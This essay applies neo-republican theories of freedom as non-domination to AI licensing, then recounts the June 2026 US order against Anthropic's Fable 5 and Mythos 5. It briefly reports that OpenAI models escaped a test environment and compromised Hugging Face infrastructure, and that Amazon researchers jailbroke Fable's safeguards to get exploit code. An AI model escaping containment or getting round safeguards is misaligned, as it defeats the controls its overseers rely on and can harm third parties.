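# Whether democratically accountable AI licensing counts as non-arbitrary interference

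## Republican freedom and AI licensing: the basic ideas

Neo-republicanism is a school of political philosophy that defines freedom as the absence of domination, meaning that people are free when nobody holds uncontrolled power over their choices. The name refers to the Roman republic and later writers who drew on its example, such as Machiavelli and James Harrington, not to the US political party. Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton University, has done the most to develop the idea. Pettit and his allies hold that a law can restrict what people do without making them unfree, if the power behind it is suitably controlled. Some AI developers now need government permission, formally or in practice, before they release their most capable models. The neo-republican view can be used to ask whether this requirement makes anyone unfree or only narrows what they may do.

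### Domination without interference

*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) defines interfering with a choice as removing, replacing, or misrepresenting one of its options, or credibly threatening to do so. A fine counts as replacement, since it turns "publish" into "publish and pay". Domination is another agent's power to interfere at will, or nearly at will, even if the agent never does so.

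The standard illustration is a kindly master who may legally whip his slaves whenever he likes but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom were simply non-interference, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, these slaves would be largely free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds the awkward consequence that a slave would become freer as he learned to read his master's moods and so provoked him less. The same difficulty arises for whole peoples. A colony that a distant empire neglects may face less interference than it does after independence, when its own parliament starts passing laws, yet few would call independence a loss of liberty.

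The same pattern can hold without ownership. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the banker Torvald dotes on his wife Nora and denies her almost nothing, but nineteenth-century law gives him enormous power over how she lives. In *A Dialogue on Republicanism*, Mantzavinos (2021) has Pettit explain to a student that Nora's latitude depends on Torvald's goodwill, and that she would lose it if he turned against her.

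Berlin pictured a free choice as a set of open doors. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at his own discretion. Even if every door is open, the doorkeeper is ultimately in charge. Similarly, a licensing office that had approved every application could still dominate the applicants if it could refuse them whenever it chose.

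Neo-republicans call power of this kind "arbitrary", a technical term that roughly means "unchecked", not random or unjust. Pettit warns against confusing an arbitrary power of interference with a power of arbitrary interference. An official who decides every case sensibly still has arbitrary power if nothing would stop her from deciding the next one out of spite. Neo-republicans disagree about whether known rules, pressure to follow people's interests, or popular control is a sufficient constraint.

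Goldwater (2020) disputes the lesson of the kindly master, arguing in *Freedom and Actual Interference* that a slave can no more have a non-interfering master than a prisoner can have a non-interfering cell. A prisoner who sits still is no freer than one who beats on the walls, because the walls constantly limit what both can do. Slavery restricts the slave just as continuously, whatever the master's temper. If this is right, the older idea of freedom as non-interference can explain why the kindly master's slave is unfree. It can also explain how a law might add to freedom, by preventing more interference than it causes.

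This is a good reply to the claim that only domination can make sense of slavery. But it implies that we should judge a licensing regime by weighing the choices it closes against those it protects, and an applicant may have a complaint that this weighing leaves out. Pettit distinguishes the worry that someone is likely to use a power from the worry that they hold it at all. Better odds of approval address only the first worry.

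### Interference without domination

The companion example shows interference without domination. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew stop their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. When he begs, they do so. The crew interfere with him severely and against what he wants at that moment, but they are not his masters, because they are carrying out his instructions on his terms. That reason would no longer hold if they kept him tied up for the rest of the voyage.

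Pettit gives a domestic example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however hard she pleads. Bob can refuse her tonight, but he must return the key tomorrow if she gives notice now. His power is not arbitrary because Andrea still controls the arrangement while it restrains her.

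States are a harder case because millions of citizens disagree about which restrictions they want, and no arrangement could let each of them regard every law as their own command. Pettit concedes this. He proposes that citizens together constrain what the state does, sharing equally in that control, and that the system also protect each of them individually. Laws that citizens make and enforce under such control restrict their choices without dominating them. Pettit contrasts this with Jeremy Bentham's view that "all coercive laws", as far as they go, take liberty away. For a neo-republican, some coercive laws are part of what makes people free, since without them the strong could do as they liked with the weak.

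An AI licensing regime could pass the republican test and still be bad policy. To show that non-interference has some value of its own, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a community that regulates its members' lives down to the tiniest detail, always under known and properly controlled rules. The members would suffer no domination but would have hardly any choices left.

Much of the public argument about AI licensing is about policy in this ordinary sense. In August 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to what he called "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that he predicted long queues of models awaiting approval and a disadvantage against China. Whether or not he is right, making the licensing office accountable to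 voters would not shorten the queues.

### Private power and state power

Neo-republicans worry about two kinds of domination. Private domination is domination by other people, or by the companies and other bodies people form, as when an employer can fire workers at will or a husband has the legal powers of Torvald in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. State domination is a government's domination of those who live under it.

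AI developers may be capable of private domination. Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, argues that those who build and deploy AI systems in healthcare, finance, the courts and public administration have uncontrolled power over the people whose cases the systems help decide. Explanations do not remove this power, just as a dictator who told his subjects exactly when, how and why he would interfere with them would remain a dictator. Maas proposes regulation by a democratically legitimate body, with legal tools that let citizens force developers to heed them. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues similarly that advertising and social media algorithms can shape what users do and think, while users have little means of holding the companies accountable.

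The usual reason for licensing AI is that a very capable model might cause a catastrophe. Neither work is about that danger, but their arguments plausibly extend to it. Pettit counts the opportunity to act with negligent indifference to other people's interests among the private powers that law should curb, and a company that alone decides whether to release a dangerous model has that opportunity on a large scale.

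A licence takes some of this power away from the company, but it does so by giving the state a new power. Pettit gives the example of a local council that hires lifeguards. The lifeguards need some authority to rescue people, but if they had unlimited power to decide who is fit to swim, they would dominate everybody on the beach. Pettit also distinguishes a state's power to treat like cases differently from its power to impose whatever laws it likes on everyone. A licensing authority could have both powers. It might refuse one company a licence that it grants a rival, and it might set the threshold above which anybody needs a licence. Requiring equal treatment would remove the grievance about the rival, but it would not limit the authority's power over the threshold.

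### What an AI licence is

An AI licensing regime is a rule or practice that requires a developer to get official permission to train, release or use a model. A duty to test a model and publish the results is not a licence if the developer may go ahead regardless. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that two proposals from 2026 differ on this point. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed an evaluator that cannot block a release. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, proposed testing modelled on aviation safety, with a government able to block or reverse deployments that fail.

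The word "practice" covers permission requirements that don't appear in a statute. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the unpublished US framework for the most advanced models is voluntary in name only.

A government can require permission at several stages in the life of a model, and the earliest is the sale of chips. Training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialised processors, so whoever controls their export has some control over who can build one. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* discusses a US scheme that sorted countries into tiers and made exceptions for small volumes. The next stage is training, where a developer would need a licence before starting a run above a set amount of computation. At both stages, officials have to judge the buyer or the plan because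 there is no finished model to test.

Most proposals concern the release of a model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government stop or discourage a developer from deploying a model that carried a serious risk of catastrophe. But a model can do damage before its release. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A licence for release alone would not have covered that evaluation, whereas a licence for internal use would require a developer to get permission before running such a model on its own premises.

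Finally, a government can leave a model on the market but decide who may use it. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to entities the US government had vetted. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a June 2026 federal ban on foreigners' use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

### Who is affected

The republican condition, in its usual short form, is that the people affected by a power must control it. We can conclude little from this about AI licensing until we specify who those people are.

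Developers are the obvious candidates for domination, since they must apply for licenses. But Pettit counts domination as a wrong only to natural persons, so a company's loss matters only through the people in it. He also considers domination most serious when it affects the basic liberties, the choices a person needs to live well in a given society. His list includes speech, association, trade under accepted property rules and the freedom to change occupation. It does not include training a frontier model, one at or near the limit of current capability, and this would be hard to add because he requires that everybody be able to exercise each basic liberty at once. The developer's staff may have a stronger claim than the firm, for example an engineer whose line of work depends on an official's permission or a researcher who cannot publish without it.

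When officials refuse or delay a licence, customers lose a tool or have to wait for it. Members of the public exposed to a model's risks lose nothing from a refusal unless they wanted the model, but a careless approval may leave them worse off than anyone else. People abroad can be developers, customers and potential victims at once.

The test for non-arbitrary interference depends on which group must control the licensing authority. If developers had to control it, they would be supervising themselves, and the public would again be subject to the private power that licensing was supposed to check. If the citizens of the licensing state control it, developers and their staff share in that control as citizens, but they are few and could lose every vote.

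Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, raises a general version of this last worry, arguing that a people strong enough to resist its government must also be strong enough to dominate any individual. Pettit answers that a people can act together only where its institutions supply a ready plan, such as an election or a court challenge. Drivers, for example, jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this gives them no joint power to attack cyclists. Pettit's answer seems right, but how much it should reassure a developer depends on the licensing law. A statute that let officials single out one company would come close to supplying a plan for dominating it.

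The republican account fits people outside the licensing country least well. Pettit frames the free society around its adult, able-minded and relatively permanent residents, and sets aside international questions. Hamilton thinks those questions come first for AI, because companies that work across borders escape the institutions of any single country. A foreign user may therefore live under the power of both the developer and the government that licenses it, without controlling either.

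The question has two parts. The first is whether an AI licensing regime could meet the republican condition for a stated group of people, and what courts, expiry dates and complaint bodies would have to do for the regime to meet it. The second is whether meeting the condition is a matter of fact. If it is, anyone who objects that licensing is domination has to show that a particular regime lacks the necessary controls, and evidence could prove them wrong. Pettit encourages this reading when he insists that "arbitrary" describes a power and does not evaluate it. But he also asks whether citizens' protection is "adequate" and which liberties are basic, and it is less clear that evidence alone could answer those questions. Domination also comes in degrees, so even agreed facts might show only that one regime dominates less than another.

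## Three accounts of when power is arbitrary

Neo-republicans agree that a licensing office dominates people if its power over them is arbitrary, but they disagree about what makes power arbitrary. The political theorist Frank Lovett thinks power is not arbitrary when known and effective rules constrain it. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit held that power is not arbitrary if something forces officials to follow the interests of the people they govern. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he focused on whether citizens share equally in controlling the state.

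Lovett's own survey of the field, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on republicanism, counts only two positions, one procedural and one democratic. He treats Pettit's later preference for the word "uncontrolled" as a gain in clarity rather than a real change of view. He may be right about what Pettit meant, but the 1997 and 2012 formulations can lead to different conclusions about an expert agency that courts and auditors keep to its task but voters cannot influence. A country that licensed AI might well set up such an agency.

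### Known and effective rules

Lovett's *What counts as arbitrary power?* defines power as non-arbitrary to the extent that effective rules, procedures or goals reliably control it and are common knowledge among everyone concerned. Common knowledge is a demanding standard, since each person must know the rule, know that the others know it, and so on. "Reliably" means that the constraint must survive changes in circumstances. A rule that officials follow only because the present director believes in rules doesn't count, because they may stop following it when she leaves. Lovett presents this definition as a departure from the usual republican view. It comes close to the traditional idea of the rule of law, extended to private power as well as the state.

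The word "goals" matters for AI because no legislature could list in advance every dangerous thing a model might do. Lovett gives the example of the US Federal Reserve, to which Congress has given wide discretion. He thinks this takes away nobody's freedom so long as the Reserve answers to a shared public understanding of its purpose and the means it may use. An AI licensing office instructed to prevent mass-casualty attacks could exercise judgement on the same terms. An office instructed to act "in the national interest" would have more trouble meeting those terms, since its officials could justify almost any decision that way.

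The main advantage of this account is that outsiders can apply it without settling what anyone's interests are. They can find out whether a rule exists, whether people know it, and what happens to officials who break it.

The main objection to the procedural definition is that an oppressive regime could count as non-arbitrary if it kept to its rules. The minutely regulated community in Lovett's encyclopedia entry is one such case, but its rules at least apply to everybody. Suppose instead that a clear and widely known statute bars the members of one religion from working on AI. The courts enforce it exactly as written, so no official can harass a member beyond what it allows or make an exception for a friend. On the procedural definition, nobody who applies the ban has arbitrary power over these people. They may reasonably feel that this definition misses what is wrong with their situation.

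A defender of Lovett has two replies. The first is that the ban is a grave injustice and we don't need to call it domination as well. The encyclopedia entry warns that if "arbitrary" simply meant "unjust", a theory of freedom would collapse into a general theory of the human good. The second reply is that we should consider the legislature rather than the officials. If the legislature can pass or repeal such bans as it pleases, no rule controls its power, and the religious minority is under arbitrary power after all.

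The second reply gives the right answer for many real governments, but the same problem arises if a constitution lays down a known procedure for enacting discriminatory laws, which a legislature could follow scrupulously. *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination* (Blunt 2015) attributes to Lovett and Christian List a version of the account that also requires the rules to be impartial. That would exclude the religious ban, but someone would then have to decide which distinctions between people are partial, and the account would be harder to apply from the outside.

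Blunt proposes to test rival accounts against the judgement that slavery is the clearest case of domination. A published and enforced code limiting when masters may punish would plausibly make slaves somewhat less dominated, but it is much harder to believe that a sufficiently complete code would end their domination while leaving them slaves. This suggests that known rules are part of what makes power non-arbitrary, and that the source and content of the rules matter too.

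### Power that must track interests

In 1997 Pettit defined interference as arbitrary when nothing forces the interfering party to track the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. His 2006 article *The Determinacy of Republican Policy* explains both parts of this definition. The interests that count are "avowable", meaning those that people are ready to avow, whether or not they ought to. A regulator therefore cannot defend a refusal by appealing to interests that citizens would have if they were wiser. The word "forced" excludes luck, so officials whose interests merely happen to coincide with the public's still have arbitrary power.

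To avoid interfering arbitrarily, a state has to track the interests that citizens avow in common, while a private party has to track the interests of the particular person it interferes with. This has an odd consequence for AI. If a state office refuses to license a model, the developer has no complaint of domination so long as something forces the office to serve the common interest. But if a cloud company with no serious competitors refuses to host the same model, it cannot defend the refusal by showing that it was good for the public. The company would need to be under pressure to respect the developer's own avowed interests.

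Axtmann (2019), in *Freedom and Political Form*, quotes Pettit as holding that non-arbitrary state power tracks "the welfare and world-view of the public", and that democratic control matters as a means to freedom, not as part of its definition. On this reading, an appointed technical body's power could in principle be non-arbitrary without any vote, if its statute, its auditors and the courts left it no room to pursue anything other than the public's welfare and world-view.

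Christopher McMahon argued in 2005 that this account leaves republicans with little to say about policy. In Pettit's reconstruction of the argument, citizens will disagree about what their common interests require, so they need a procedure for settling such disagreements, and their common interests must support that procedure. In most cases reasonable people could take either side, so the procedure's approval is what makes a policy non-arbitrary, rather than evidence that the policy was already the right answer. Non-domination therefore cannot guide the government's choice, because every policy reached by the right procedure would be equally free of domination. Pettit compares this to settling a matter by tossing a fair coin, where whichever side comes up is fair and there is no other standard for checking the result.

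Experts might disagree in good faith about how much training computation a developer can use before needing a licence, with one group defending a threshold ten times higher than another's. If McMahon is right, republicans can insist on a decent procedure for choosing between the two thresholds but can say nothing more about the choice. A developer who thought the lower threshold dominating would have no republican argument against it once the legislature had voted.

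Pettit replies that the conclusion follows from McMahon's premises, but that he does not hold those premises. McMahon treats "arbitrary" as a normative term, meaning roughly "without proper licence". Pettit treats it as a factual term that depends on whether something forces officials to track common interests, which people with different values can in principle agree about. He also reverses the order of explanation. A tax that is forced to track common interests is already non-arbitrary, which is why it is likely to win approval under a suitable procedure.

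He then says that a state should first discard the measures that offend against common interests. Many equally good measures may remain, and the state should pick one by a procedure that also accords with common interests, such as a parliamentary vote, a referendum or referral to an independent commission. No real state will do this perfectly, and even a perfect one would leave some private domination in place. The state may have no effective remedy, as when formal intervention makes domestic abuse worse, or it may have no authority to act, because citizens do not avow a common interest in its acting. Republicans will therefore always have grounds for complaint, whatever the government has approved.

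This answers the charge that republicans would have to accept any result of a fair procedure. A legislature that voted for a threshold to please one large company would have chosen wrongly even if it followed every rule. This answer is less successful against the charge of indeterminacy, because Pettit concedes that several measures will normally survive the first stage. Licensing, compulsory insurance and strict liability for harm might all survive it, as might a range of thresholds. So the interest-tracking account can help us judge whether a particular licensing regime dominates people, but perhaps not whether to have one.

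Pettit's remarks about authority create a further difficulty for licensing. He says that a state may be unable to curb private domination without acting arbitrarily where people disagree, perhaps reasonably, about whether the domination exists, whether the state can do anything useful about it, or whether acting would serve the common interest overall. People disagree about all three in the case of frontier AI. If disagreement alone removed a state's authority, hardly any new regulation would count as non-arbitrary, so Pettit presumably needs some way for a state to act while people still disagree. The two-stage choice may supply one, but only where citizens already share an interest in having the matter settled.

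### Equal control by citizens

Control was part of the 1997 account but became central only later. Dzoba's *Guarding Against Imperium* traces the change to critics such as Ian Carter. Carter objected that, on Pettit's view, whether a state's interference reduces your freedom seems to depend on how far you put the common interest above your own. He concluded that the definition relied on a moral view about the proper role of the state. Pettit answered that the test is whether the person subject to the power can in fact check it. If she can, officials have little choice but to respect the interests she avows, and nobody has to decide whether those interests are the right ones.

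Control in this sense requires more than influence. Dzoba quotes Pettit's requirement that people use their influence to "impose a relevant direction" on the process. Silva (2015), in *Non-domination and Political Institutions*, mentions Pettit's example of an ordinary citizen who tries to direct traffic at a busy intersection. He will certainly affect the cars, but he may not get them to go where he wants. Similarly, if a licensing office received ten thousand public comments and changed its draft rule in response, but in ways nobody had asked for, the public would have influenced the office without controlling it.

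Pettit's 2012 book adds that popular control has to be individualised, unconditioned and efficacious. It is individualised if each citizen has an equal share in it, rather than the people controlling the state only as a mass. It is unconditioned if it does not depend on anyone's willingness to go along with it. If a president obeys the courts only while it suits her, the public has only influence that she can withdraw. It is efficacious if it is strong enough that people who lose have no reason to see the outcome as the work of a will set against them.

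Pettit calls the corresponding test the "tough luck" test. Suppose the state decides to build a prison in your backyard. You will be unhappy about this under any constitution. He asks whether the way the state makes decisions entitles you to regard the result as tough luck, because the system could have produced it without any hostility or indifference from the authorities. Your feelings don't settle the question, since you may wrongly believe that an official's malice was decisive. The decision can pass the test even if officials were malicious, provided the system, working properly, would have chosen your backyard anyway. You can also accept that the decision passes and still campaign to have the prison moved.

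This is useful for AI licensing because we don't have to know officials' motives. If the head of an agency openly dislikes a company and refuses it a licence, the refusal might still be tough luck. To find out, we would ask whether the agency had also refused a rival whose model had the same test results, and whether a different head would have been bound to make the same decision.

Pettit thinks a system can meet the test if it gives citizens several kinds of control, and elections supply one of them. He argues that elections remind citizens of their power, prompt them to see officials as their servants, and commit sincere participants to defending the freedom of speech, information and association that campaigns rely on. His case does not depend on elections picking good people, which he thinks they do only moderately well and sometimes very badly.

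But Pettit would not have every official elected. Courts, statistical bureaus and the authorities that set interest rates have narrow tasks, and election would tempt them to please particular supporters. He prefers to have their members appointed, under rules that make their work transparent and keep them to their assigned tasks. An AI licensing office seems to belong in this group. If so, its director need not be elected, but the public must be able to find out what the director is doing.

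No electorate will remove a government over one refused licence, but the applicant can contest the refusal by going to court, talking to journalists or organising a protest. Pettit regards people who do this as acting in the name of the whole citizenry, so long as others accept that they are entitled to do so under the constitution. For contestation to work, citizens need independent media and good information about what officials have done.

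Pettit also wants constraints that weaken the government's ability to resist control, including entrenched rights and what he calls a rule of common reasons, which requires officials to justify their decisions by considerations that all sides treat as relevant. Under this rule, a regulator could cite the fact that a company's model helps people make nerve agents, but not the fact that its founder gave money to the opposition.

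By this standard, an expert body that served the public very well but was outside its control would still dominate the public. On Silva's summary of the 2012 position, a state is legitimate if the people properly control its policies, and democratic if it is legitimate. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit compares three approaches on which a state is legitimate only if its will does not dominate its citizens. He argues that only the control approach prevents this domination.

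Dzoba accepts the ideal but doubts that Pettit's institutions achieve it. Elected legislators have far more influence over laws than the people who elect them, and Pettit gives ordinary citizens no reliable way to turn their influence into the results they want. Dzoba therefore proposes making it easier for poorer citizens to win office and giving people outside the legislature ways to check it directly. This gap in influence would be wider in AI licensing. Citizens elect legislators, the legislators write a statute, a minister appoints officials under it, and the officials hire specialists to test the models. Voters who wanted stricter testing could lose influence over the process at any of these steps.

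### One refusal in four versions

Suppose a parliament passes a public law requiring a licence for every AI model above a certain size. The licensing office must refuse any model that, in testing, gives untrained people substantial help in making a biological weapon. Vera, who runs a small AI company, applies for a licence. The office tests her model, shows her the results, and holds a hearing, where she argues that her safety filters would prevent misuse. It then refuses the licence and gives written reasons. She may appeal to a court that can order the office to grant the licence. The parliament was fairly elected, and in practice the courts and the public keep the office to its purpose. Vera still thinks the decision is wrong and wants to release her model.

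On all three accounts the refusal is interference without domination, even though Vera objects to it. A known rule controls the office. The courts force the office to serve an interest in not being the victim of a biological attack, which nearly every citizen, including Vera, would avow. She has the same share as everyone else in a system that could have reached this result without being hostile to her.

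Now suppose the office keeps its rule secret. A panel of judges with security clearance makes sure that it applies the same standard as before, but Vera learns only that her model has failed. On Lovett's definition, this power is arbitrary however careful the judges are, because the people concerned do not know the rule.

The verdict on the interest-tracking account is less certain. Citizens might accept that publishing a detailed rule would show terrorists which capabilities to look for, and the panel might still force the office to serve its purpose. The secret rule probably fails on the popular-control account. Citizens cannot direct something they cannot see, and the rule-of-law constraints that Pettit wants them to impose on the state include enabling people to know the laws. An office could avoid most of this trouble by publishing the standard and keeping only the test questions secret,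 as school examiners do.

In the next version, the rule is public again, but the office's decisions cannot be appealed. Lovett's definition does not mention appeals, so whether the office's power is arbitrary depends on whether something else makes the rule effective. An inspector with power to reverse bad refusals might be enough, but if nobody can correct the office, it can ignore the rule.

The interest-tracking account gives a similar answer for a different reason. An office without an appeal might decide well for years, but if only the good sense of its officials kept it on course, nothing would be forcing it to. On the popular-control account, the public as a whole would keep some control, since voters could still change the law or remove the minister. Vera would have very little, because a general election will not turn on her model. She could complain to the press, but an editor is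 not obliged to listen and cannot grant her a licence. (Restoring the appeal gives power to judges, and some critics think that this only changes who dominates her.)

In the last version, Vera has the hearing, the public rule and the appeal, but she belongs to a minority that always loses. She and a few thousand others believe developers should let anyone download their models. For twenty years every parliament has passed licensing rules that make this nearly impossible, with no prospect of change.

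Lovett's verdict stays the same, because the rules have not changed. The interest-tracking verdict depends on why the minority loses. A rule that prevents biological attacks serves an interest Vera shares, even if she would have written it differently, but a rule that in fact protects established companies from free competitors does not. The case is much harder on the popular-control account, because it is unclear what Vera's equal share of control amounts to if her side never wins.

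### What an equal share is worth

An equal share of control over the state does not seem to put any individual in control of it, even someone who is usually on the winning side. Ulysses gave his crew their orders, and Andrea decided when Bob should return her key, but Vera only cast one vote among millions. If she had stayed at home, the same parliament would have passed the same law.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny made a version of this objection in a 2023 book. As Pettit reports the argument, republicans could free citizens from the state's "alien" power only by turning its commands into commands that each citizen gives herself, which is impossible. Kolodny thinks the real evil is subordination, or being another person's inferior. Because the state "is, when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people", a citizen can rank below the people who run it, though not below the institution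 itself.

Kolodny thinks this problem, unlike domination, has a solution. The officials' power will no longer be that of superiors if impersonal reasons justify it and guide its use, their decisions also bind them, citizens have equal opportunity to influence those decisions, and officials answer to citizens and not the other way round.

In his 2026 reply, Pettit grants the point about commands and relies on citizens jointly constraining the state. He separately requires that each citizen be suitably protected. He therefore claims that the licensing office cannot treat Vera as it likes, and that she has the same part as anyone else in keeping things that way, without claiming that she controls the office.

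This seems to me the best answer available to him, but its drawback is that Vera, if she is free, is free because others are restrained in how they treat her and not, like Ulysses, because she chose her own restraint. That view is closer to Lovett's than the word "control" suggests, though it adds political equality.

Pettit also objects that Kolodny's conditions could be mere ideals that conscientious officials choose to follow. If the head of the licensing office gives reasons and listens to applicants because she thinks she should, her successor may think otherwise. Pettit wants a constitution to impose such conditions. Kolodny's conditions can still be met when the law requires them, so on this point the two could support the same licensing law for different reasons.

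Kolodny also takes up Simpson's objection that a people able to check the state could dominate individuals. Pettit answers that the people have no plan for doing so. Kolodny argues that they would not need one, because they could simply stop checking the state and let it do the harm. Pettit replies that people can have a plan for checking the state without having a plan to stop, just as drivers who follow the rules of the road have no joint plan for abandoning them.

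This works for a whole constitution, which nobody knows how to disable, but much less well for a particular safeguard. A parliamentary majority knows it can remove Vera's right of appeal by amending the licensing act. Pettit's remedy, in other work, is that citizens should be able to change the means of popular control only under special conditions, such as a referendum that requires more than a simple majority. A right of appeal that the next parliament could repeal by an ordinary vote would lack this protection.

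The problem of the permanent minority remains, because people can have equal influence by Kolodny's formal definition and still never decide a vote. Two people have equal influence in this sense if their votes would have the same chance of being decisive, assuming that every pattern of other votes is equally likely. In a committee of five that decides by majority, a member's vote is decisive when the other four split two against two. This happens in 6 of the 16 possible patterns, so each member has a 3/8 chance of being decisive. If three of the members always vote together, the other two will never cast a decisive vote, because the four members besides either of them can never split evenly. All five still have equal influence by the definition, because it doesn't depend on how people actually vote. Kolodny acknowledges that the definition could be met where there is a persistent minority,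 or even widespread gerrymandering.

Pettit asks for more than this. In his version of the tough luck test, the system has to be adequately responsive to those who lose, and as responsive to them as to any other group. It is hard to say how often a group may lose before the system stops being responsive to it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains Lovett's distinction between groups that could act together and groups whose members can expect each other to do so. A professor has little to fear from a class, although the students could drive him out if they all tried, because no student can expect the others to join in. A homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant is in real danger of being ejected, because any diner who objects to him can count on support from the other diners and the staff. Lovett calls the diners a "latent team", a group that has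 already solved, or is about to solve, the problem of acting together.

A majority that has voted the same way on AI for twenty years resembles the diners more than the students. Its members know one another's views and can act on them at every election. Pettit's claim that the people have no plan for interfering with particular individuals is weakest here. The minority's protection must come from things the majority cannot vote away, such as entrenched rights and the requirement to give reasons that everyone can recognise. While these hold, the majority still owes Vera's side a justification after outvoting it, but if they fail, I doubt anyone could honestly call her defeat bad luck.

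A minority that is outvoted only on licensing, and wins its share of other disputes, has a weaker complaint than one that loses on everything. It also isn't obvious that AI developers lack influence. Kolodny distinguishes formal influence, which comes from votes, from informal influence, which can come from money and access. A few large companies with good lobbyists might easily have more than an equal share of control over the licensing rules. The people with cause to complain would then be small developers like Vera and members of the public who bear the risk of a careless approval.

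### What each account requires of a licensing regime

- On the procedural account, the regime needs a public rule or goal that is specific enough for outsiders to tell when the office has departed from it. Some court or inspector must be able to correct departures, and the arrangement must survive a change of officials. Changes to the rule must also follow a known procedure.
- On the interest-tracking account, the regime needs a purpose that citizens would themselves avow in common, and something that forces the office to serve that purpose even when its staff or a favoured company would prefer otherwise. People who think the office has failed must be able to challenge it, including those whom a careless approval puts at risk.
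- On the popular-control account, citizens need an equal say in electing the legislators who write the licensing law, and open channels for contesting what the office does with it. The office needs a narrow brief and must work in public view. Minorities need safeguards that an ordinary majority cannot repeal, and a refused applicant needs good reason to think that the answer would have been the same from officials who wished her well.

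## The June 2026 order against Anthropic and the unpublished release framework

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable AI models, ten days after President Trump had signed an order disclaiming any requirement to license such models. The government had never before used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market. Journalists obtained much of the correspondence, but the government has published very little of its reasoning.

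### An order that disclaims licensing

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced that a new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. The order gave agencies sixty days to build a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of such models and to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to them. The director of the National Security Agency would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could let officials examine a covered model for up to thirty days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help to choose.

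Section 3(c) then provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer limits only what that section authorises. Section 5(a) preserves agencies' powers under other laws, so a department that could already demand licences could still do so. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not have sued to hold the president to the disclaimer. In Pettit's terms, the president's restraint depended on his own goodwill.

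The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model and that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers do not join. Officials worried about those gaps had a reason to keep a stronger tool available.

### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The company had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers. A person close to the company said the government had approved the release, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk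 of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, the company would need a licence "until further notice" to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had roughly ninety minutes to do so.

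The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody, including Americans. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been evaluating the models, also lost access.

Bloomberg and Reuters both saw the letter but described its reasoning differently. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions beyond citing laws on technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use. Reuters reported that he noted a risk of such use by China, Russia or other countries of concern. The two reports may differ only over what counts as a reason, since naming a danger does not explain why a particular model poses it. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)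 that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a technique for getting round a model's safeguards.

Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than a hundred American companies and agencies on an approved list, while Fable remained unavailable. On June 30 he withdrew the controls completely, and customers regained access to Fable the next day.

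### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts the government's side, as given by David Sacks. A trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, showed that it could defeat Fable's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and it refused. Sacks said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a reluctant last resort. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials were separately concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China.

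Anthropic agrees that Amazon researchers bypassed a safeguard, and that in one case Fable then produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. It disputes the importance of this. It tested other models on the same material, and all of them, including its own older models, could produce the same demonstration. More than eighty cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also leads to more refusals of innocent programming requests.

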